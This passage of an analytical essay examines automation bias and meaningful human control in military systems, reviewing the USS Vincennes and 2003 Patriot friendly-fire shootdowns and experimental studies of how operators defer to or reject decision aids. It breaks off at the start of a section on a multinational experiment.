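# Automation bias in military systems and the debate over meaningful human control

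## What automation bias is, and what happened on the USS Vincennes in 1988

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output as correct and to ignore, or not look for, information that contradicts it. It matters most with decision support systems, which filter information or recommend an action but leave the decision to a person. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, considered the bias especially troublesome in military command, where people must choose quickly among many options.

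Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person commits an error of commission by following a machine's wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested West Point cadets for both tendencies. They point out that a person who lacks one does not necessarily have the other, since someone without automation bias may simply use the machine well.

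Designers leave decisions to people partly because algorithms cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. How much the person decides varies widely, and in 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the range with a ten-level scale.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lists the options | Choosing and acting |
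| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| **4** | **Suggests one option** | **Accepting or rejecting it, and acting** |
| **5** | **Acts on its suggestion if the person approves** | **Approving** |
| **6** | **Acts on its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time** | **Vetoing** |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
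| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Almost nothing |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

A person is in the loop if the weapon fires only when that person authorises it. Level 5 is the clearest case, but level 4 also qualifies because the computer suggests an action and the person must act. At level 6 the person is on the loop, meaning the weapon fires unless someone stops it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a level 6 weapon meets that description whenever its supervisor does nothing.

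In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can gather nearly all the information while leaving the choice of action entirely to people.

Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people keep real rather than just formal control over the use of force, though people disagree about exactly what it requires. Automation bias threatens this control because a person who approves whatever the computer proposes has the formal power to refuse but never really uses it.

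The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The case often comes up in writing on automation and war, but it is an awkward example of automation bias because the ship's computers had the airliner's altitude and transponder code right.

### What the Aegis system did

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joined a long-range radar to computers that tracked and displayed aircraft and controlled missiles. The fullest account of the system's role in the downing is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. In his review of it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People had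 to make that judgement, and the radar operators could not even tell a large contact from a small one.

Four large screens in the Combat Information Center displayed each contact as a symbol with its course, speed and label. They could not display altitude in real time, so operators had to select a contact and read its altitude from a small read-out at their own consoles. A separate device, the remote control indicator, displayed replies from transponders, the radio sets that aircraft use to answer an interrogating signal. Only military aircraft used Mode II. Civil aircraft used Mode III, which military aircraft could also use.

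### Seven minutes

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force, and intelligence reports warned of an assault around the Fourth of July. The Vincennes had never been in combat. At 10:13 local time that morning, it opened fire on Iranian gunboats, one of which had shot at its helicopter.

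At **10:17**, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Its transponder transmitted Mode III, code 6760, throughout the flight. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator, following procedure, designated it "unknown, assumed enemy". The flight had been scheduled for 9:50 and left 27 minutes late. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, gives a delay of 18 minutes, presumably because one table in the investigation lists the departure as 9:59.

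At 10:18, the identification supervisor checked the list of commercial flights. According to Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, the supervisor concluded from the late departure that the aircraft was not Flight 655.

At 10:19, the ship began to radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the civil one. Nobody answered. The investigators thought the pilots were probably not listening because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers.

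At 10:20, the supervisor's remote control indicator displayed Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14. The Aegis computers held only a Mode III code, 6760. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped run the air picture, interrogated the contact again and got only a Mode III reply. Another operator nevertheless labelled it an F-14 on the large screens. In the same minute, one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell about the room.

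At 10:21, the airliner climbed through 7,000 feet, 29 miles from the ship. The captain's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that the Vincennes would engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned it first. One officer saw the altitude rising, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers III, raised a hand to acknowledge the call.

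**10:22.** The contact passed the 20-mile mark at about 10,000 feet. Rogers held fire, because the ship's sensors had picked up no fighter radar.

At 10:23 the airliner was 16 miles from the ship, at 11,230 feet. The altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then the coordinator, who feared that the gun battle was distracting the commanders, began using every gap on the internal circuit to report that the aircraft was descending.

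At 10:24, Aegis recorded the airliner still climbing, at 12,370 feet and 380 knots, but the identification supervisor remembered it descending, at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24:05. Two missiles struck the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

Rogers had first heard of a possible threat less than four minutes earlier. His subordinates had told him that the contact was an F-14, that it was transmitting a military code and ignoring warnings, and that it was descending and accelerating toward the ship. It was flying three or four miles off the centre of its airway, and the airliners he was used to seeing kept to the middle. To the west, an Iranian patrol plane that could have guided an attack had turned inbound. Rogers did not know that the ship's computers were tracking a climbing aircraft with a civil code. He had kept his large screen on the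 gunboats, and he usually left the console read-outs to the operators, who he thought were better trained to read them.

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether the false altitude mattered. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, and he doubted that this information alone was decisive. He argued that an attacker could also have come in at 13,000 feet, and that the crew would still have treated the contact as hostile without the F-14 label. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

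### A display that hid the climb

Cummings attributes the shootdown to a badly designed interface. The display did not show the rate of altitude change, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare readings from different moments and subtract them mid-battle. The airliner was climbing toward the ship, not away from it as Cummings writes. This made the altitude trend even more important, because little else about an approaching aircraft could have made it look harmless.

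Crowe's review supports much of this. He recommended that the Navy look at putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that a captain would not have to shift attention between displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The missing trend indicator explains how busy officers could fail to catch a false report, but it explains less well how the report arose, because anyone who looked at a read-out twice would have seen the altitude increase. Crist could find no logical explanation for the coordinator's reports. Range was falling the whole time, and the investigators suggested that the coordinator might have swapped altitude and range on the read-out, or called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes.

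Rogers had another explanation, and Dotterway found support for it on the data tapes. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. When the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, Aegis switched to that number without alerting anyone, and 4474 became available for reuse. Another ship happened to assign it to an American A-6 attack jet more than 100 miles away. Near the 20-mile mark, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. By his account, an operator typed in the number and reported an aircraft descending fast from 12,000 feet.

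The tapes confirm that someone called up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, at a range of 110 miles. The investigators had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers because no second aircraft carried the number 4131, but that doesn't address Rogers's claim about 4474. The timing weakens his account, since those five seconds at 10:22 might have suggested a descent, but the coordinator was still reporting one at 10:24.

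### A crew that saw the attack it expected

The tapes and the crew's memories disagreed so widely that Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator's mind, once certain of an F-14 attack, rejected data that did not fit. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, though Crowe was not sure that they had reached it independently. Such support also deserves less weight because some of the witnesses may have been remembering the crash. The investigators traced one memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's true altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

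The mistake also reached senior officials. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor, as the *Los Angeles Times* recounted in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Rochlin accepts that stress contributed but denies that it explains the event. He argues that the investigators should have asked why the information that reached the captain was so far from reality. Five psychologists who testified to the House Armed Services Committee that October also warned against stopping at "operator error" when the technology around the operators had become so complex. Rochlin's best evidence is that the Sides, a less advanced ship 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and identified it as an airliner.

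That comparison is less straightforward than he suggests. Operators on the Sides did read a civil code and guess that it was a pilgrim flight, but the officer they say they told does not remember hearing it. Their captain dismissed the contact for other reasons: its course relative to his own ship, the F-14's limited use against ships, precedent, and the absence of radar emissions. The Sides was also not fighting gunboats. Its record does establish that a trained crew could see something other than an expected attack in those signals.

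### A crew that rejected the machine

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that output and relied on its own wrong judgement. The claim about Aegis conflicts with Crowe's review. The system supplied an altitude and a transponder code but did not identify the aircraft. The code could not show that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft had also transmitted in Mode III.

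The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that crew members relied on colleagues rather than on correct machine data. The coordinator had a fresh Mode III reply but still believed the aircraft was an F-14. The air-warfare adviser passed the report of a descent to Rogers without looking at the read-out in front of him, which would have contradicted it. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. This probably wasn't aversion, because most of those involved never consulted the data they supposedly rejected, and nobody voiced distrust of Aegis. The crew also readily believed the ship's electronics when the reading was Mode II.

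### Where automation bias fits

The Mode II reading is the closest the event comes to automation bias. The remote control indicator received replies from a set distance, which an operator had to adjust by hand as the contact moved. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. The investigators concluded that the device was still set to receive replies from the airport, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had probably carried in a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor treated the code on the screen as the airliner's, and others accepted it although the main system showed something else.

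Even this is not strictly an error of commission, because the indicator recommended nothing and its reading was probably true of some other aircraft. If Rogers is right about track 4474, the first report of a descent also came from a reading of another aircraft. It would then be something like an error of omission as well, because the system changed the track number without alerting the crew.

The rest of the altitude story does not fit automation bias, because officers trusted people over a machine that was right. Cummings does not claim that it fits. She does not discuss the Vincennes in her 2004 paper on automation bias, and in her 2006 paper she treats it as an interface failure. In identifying the aircraft, Aegis operated near the bottom of the ten-level scale, with no proposal for anyone to approve or veto. Rogers was fully in the loop, since the missiles could not launch until he turned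 a key. The US Department of Defense investigators thought that he might not have fired if he had relied on the computers alone.

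## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a mode in which it fires unless somebody stops it, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had to authorise a launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

US units carried out 11 Patriot engagements in that campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18% (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives 25% because it adds a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the battery. The 18% figure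 is better because Patriot did not fire in that incident.

The 18% is the share of firings that hit friendly aircraft. The risk to each friendly flight was much lower, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to a shootdown.

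### Two ways to fire

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer identifies and ranks threats, but the operator is "in the loop" and must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the operator is only "on the loop", supervising the system without having to authorise each engagement. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that the Patriot has separate settings for identification and firing. The computer can label a track friendly, unknown or hostile by itself even when a person must authorise the shot. An operator in semi-automatic mode may therefore be approving an attack based on a label the computer assigned.

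The firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls learning this from one of the contractor's engineers. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls the inherited logic too brittle for such ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

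Intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one, so in the 1991 Gulf War Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic mode, although scientists soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

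### The British Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The aircraft's transponder did not reply when interrogated. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

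Earlier failures had deprived the battery of evidence that could have saved the aircraft:

- The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they lacked the wider air picture.
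- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just the known threat from Iraq.

The crew made an error of commission when they acted on Patriot's classification of a friendly Tornado as a missile. The Ministry of Defence notes that the US Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

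It is less clear that the crew ignored evidence against the system's classification of the Tornado, because their one independent check, the transponder, seemed to confirm it. A more sceptical crew seeing the same screen might also have fired. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

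The crew that shot down the Tornado was probably in the loop. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. They can hardly mean the F/A-18 shootdown, since Hawley says the batteries involved in it were in automatic mode. He also says automatic mode was the Army's general practice by then, but he does not specify the mode of the battery that hit the Tornado.

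### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. A battery could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and its command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, which its crew decided was heading for them. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident", according to the Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

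There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Ding adds that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the same interference had produced both. According to a confidential Army briefing described by CBS-11 (2004), a battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks before the invasion.

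The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, a PAC-3, turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. It searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

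The Washington Post reports instead that the command centre directed the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. However, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes the investigators as writing that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and broke the procedures for doing so. If the copy is accurate, the official wording fits Hawley's account better.

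On that account, the director misunderstood, or forgot, what mode the batteries were in. Everyone had accepted a false track, which is a kind of deference, but the director had not yet accepted a recommendation to fire. The new safeguard contributed to the mistake because, with launchers on standby and computers on automatic, an order that sounded like preparation was in effect the order to shoot. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

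The missile could still have been aborted in flight. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

### Ten seconds to veto

Cummings writes that in the Patriot shootdowns, operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution and did not. This description fits neither event well. If the British account is right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing to veto, because the missile would not have launched unless they fired it. They also had about a minute to decide. Hawley puts the time for that decision at under ten seconds. He may mean only the last stage, but he does not explain the difference.

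In the F/A-18 case, the director had a veto but did not realise that there was anything to veto. A longer countdown might have helped if somebody had used the extra time to check the mode, but it would not by itself have made the director aware that a countdown was running.

### The view from inside the Army

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automatic mode. He failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

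Hawley is judging his own forecast, and he concedes that his field is good at predicting kinds of error but poor at predicting when or how often they will occur. But operational tests before the war had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and neither the software upgrades nor the training fully fixed the problem. The Defense Science Board separately concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

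Hawley concluded that automation had turned operators into monitors, and that people are bad at monitoring. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who has had nothing to do for hours must suddenly work out what is happening and whether the computer is wrong about it. This takes expertise that the Army was not developing. Its own board of inquiry criticised training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts, then moved them on before they became proficient.

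Patriot was formally under human control throughout. Department of Defense policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He therefore places less blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them to do, than on the people who designed the system and decided how to train for it.

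It is unclear how much improved training would help. Hawley admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. When the Army tested software intended to fix the problems of 2003, operators still made similar mistakes too often.

Hawley would keep automatic mode but have crews learn from difficult cases when to distrust it. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who check every shot may be overwhelmed and let some through. The 2003 record partly supports him. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the attacking missiles caused no damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask, so this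 effectively took Patriot out of the war.

### Decisions made years before

Ding, a political scientist, thinks that explanations centred on crews and their training miss an earlier cause, which is the way the US military buys software. In the "waterfall" model, officials and contractors settle the requirements first, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Users have little influence until near the end, when changes have become slow and expensive. The result can be a confusing display, a hazard that developers did not foresee, or a known fault that nobody fixes.

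His best evidence concerns the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the mid-1970s he pressed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but he lost the argument. Cummings blames the shootdown on the lack of that feature. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, an unusually specific account, though it is only one man's recollection.

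An earlier Patriot failure also fits the theory. In 1991 a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error that grew the longer Patriot's computer ran had degraded the system's tracking. Specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

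Ding's argument is weaker for the 2003 shootdowns. Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles do support it, since developers working closely with crews might have made them adjustable to local threats. But he also blames identification technology built by Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, whereas the Ministry of Defence found that the battery's encrypted interrogator was working and that the fault was in the Tornado. The missing codes and radios were deployment failures. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. The British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado counts against this view.

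Ding's one success story is a flight-planning program that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers fixed it within hours with users' help. The case is weak evidence that the same method would make weapons safer, because, as Ding acknowledges, it was a single mission with different stakes.

### Army and Navy habits

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put more weight on the organisation that uses a system. Patriot and Aegis have similar modes, in which they either identify threats for a person to engage or fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. The Army made automatic engagement its default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and its training material warns that equipment may fail.

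This comparison shows that the hardware's level of automation does not determine how much people will rely on it. It is weaker evidence that the Navy's habits explain the Vincennes shootdown, as CSET's contrast between a bias towards the system and a bias towards the human might suggest. The Navy manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, and may reflect lessons from it. The manual also advises that if time is short and no correct transponder reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in much the same way.

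### The Super Hornet and Kuwait

In December 2024 the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet during operations against the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen that had been firing missiles at Navy ships. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the ship had misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-ship cruise missile. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." Navy investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems, some systemic, contributed to the shootdown and to a near miss.

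The five-minute delay is a failure of command, but it does not prove that anyone had deferred to a computer. A false identification can come from the equipment, the people reading it, or both. Similarly, the 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait is a case of automation bias only if investigators find that somebody accepted a machine's wrong output.

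## Experiments on automation bias, from 2004 to 2026

After an accident, investigators can rarely establish what an operator would have done without the machine, but experimenters can do so by giving the machine to only half of the participants. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in a flight simulation published in 1999, which Cummings relies on. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, contains the fullest description of the method.

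Eighty students each flew eight short simulated trials on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

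Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students followed the wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages for the 1999 article. One sentence in the NASA report puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, which is probably a mistake, since the report's own average works out to 59%.

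Cummings overstates the result in her 2006 paper, where she writes that 39 of 40 participants "almost always" followed incorrect advice. Skitka's breakdown is consistent with a total of 39 participants. All but one followed at least one wrong instruction, but only nine followed all six, and 16 followed three or fewer.

The aided group also did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid's correct instructions prevented more errors than its failures caused. That makes the aid worth using if every event matters equally, but the case for it is much weaker if one of the new errors could destroy a friendly aircraft.

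Students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though, on average, they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Blind faith in the computer therefore does not explain the errors. Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today reported that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

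### Choosing a missile to divert

Cummings applied this research to military command in her 2004 paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. She argues that designers keep a person in the system because algorithms are brittle, but that a finished recommendation gives that person a reason to stop looking further, especially when time is short. As the computer makes more of the decision, the person becomes less likely to catch its mistakes.

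Cummings's own example was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When an urgent target appears, the operator has to decide quickly which missile to divert. Cummings used paper prototypes to compare speed and accuracy with two displays. One gave the operator a filtered list of candidate missiles, and the other ranked the candidates and recommended one, which is roughly the step from level 3 to level 4 on the ten-level scale. As a result of the comparison, the ranking was dropped from the design.

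The decision is interesting because few experiments in this field have changed the design of a weapon's controls. But it is weak evidence, because Cummings reports no effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell how many errors the ranking caused or how much time it saved. Paper prototypes also cannot reproduce the pressure of a real retargeting decision, where she expects the bias to be worst. The 1999 simulation supports her position more strongly, although the people with the aid still did better overall.

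Cummings proposes automating repetitive work and keeping people active in the decision. She accepts in her 2006 paper that this gives operators more to do, and argues that a decision aid should prioritize the quality of decisions over their speed. This approach suits a Tomahawk operator with some minutes to spare better than a Patriot crew facing several ballistic missiles at once.

### The moral buffer

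In 2006 Cummings added a moral explanation to the cognitive one. She argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" by distancing people psychologically from the harm they do. Someone who approves a strike on a screen does not see the victims and may come to feel that the computer made the choice.

Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks when they could see the supposed victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and out of contact. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, which suggested that the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. She worries that hospital staff could treat APACHE, a program for judging when further treatment would be futile, as if it had made the decision to end life support. She also objects to a military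 planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

None of this tests the moral buffer directly. Milgram varied the distance from the victim without putting a computer in between, and the students gave opinions about responsibility rather than making decisions. Distance might also make operators more willing to fire without making them worse at noticing a misidentified target. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado thought they were shooting at a missile with nobody aboard, so moral distance explains little about that case.

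The idea that people hand responsibility to the computer has better support. In the 1999 simulation, students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered that question after the trials, so those who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done.

### Accountability and training

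If handing over responsibility causes errors, making people answer for their decisions should reduce those errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a study published in 2000. Cummings reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall.

The effect did not appear in professional pilots. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this emerged only when the researchers reanalysed the data, and conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking. Airline pilots answer for their flying every day, so the experiment may have added little accountability. Military operators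 are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect. Some pilots also remembered expected cues that had not been present, much as people aboard the Vincennes remembered a descent that the ship's computers had not recorded.

Training has had mixed results. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, after one of three kinds of training. Students told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check followed 3.31. Those who were also taught about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. Only this third kind of training made a statistically significant difference, and it did not reduce errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect.

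A second crew member did not help either, as pairs in this experiment did neither better nor worse than people working alone. The result does not support Cummings's suggestion to involve as few people as possible because individuals make less effort in groups, or the Navy's practice of having several sailors help identify an aircraft. However, the "co-pilots" also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, so the result is weak evidence about a crew member whose only job is to check.

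Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this review that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the computer's output and verify it independently. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" label suggests that reminding people to check is not enough. They probably have to do part of the task themselves before seeing the computer's answer.

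### Reliability, workload and experience

People are worse at catching the mistakes of an aid that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. Consistency may matter as much, because people have repeated reasons to check an aid that is visibly good on some days and poor on others. Either way, improving a system like Patriot may reduce its errors but make its crews less able to catch those that remain.

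The evidence on workload is less consistent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices became complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the rate of automation bias errors.

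Researchers also disagree about how much expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish fast, so lack of effort could explain much of the bias in those studies.

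In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, so experience helped a great deal, but even they got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these errors, because people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

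### Friend or enemy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a setting closer to war, in an experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024. Their 9,000 participants were adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers.

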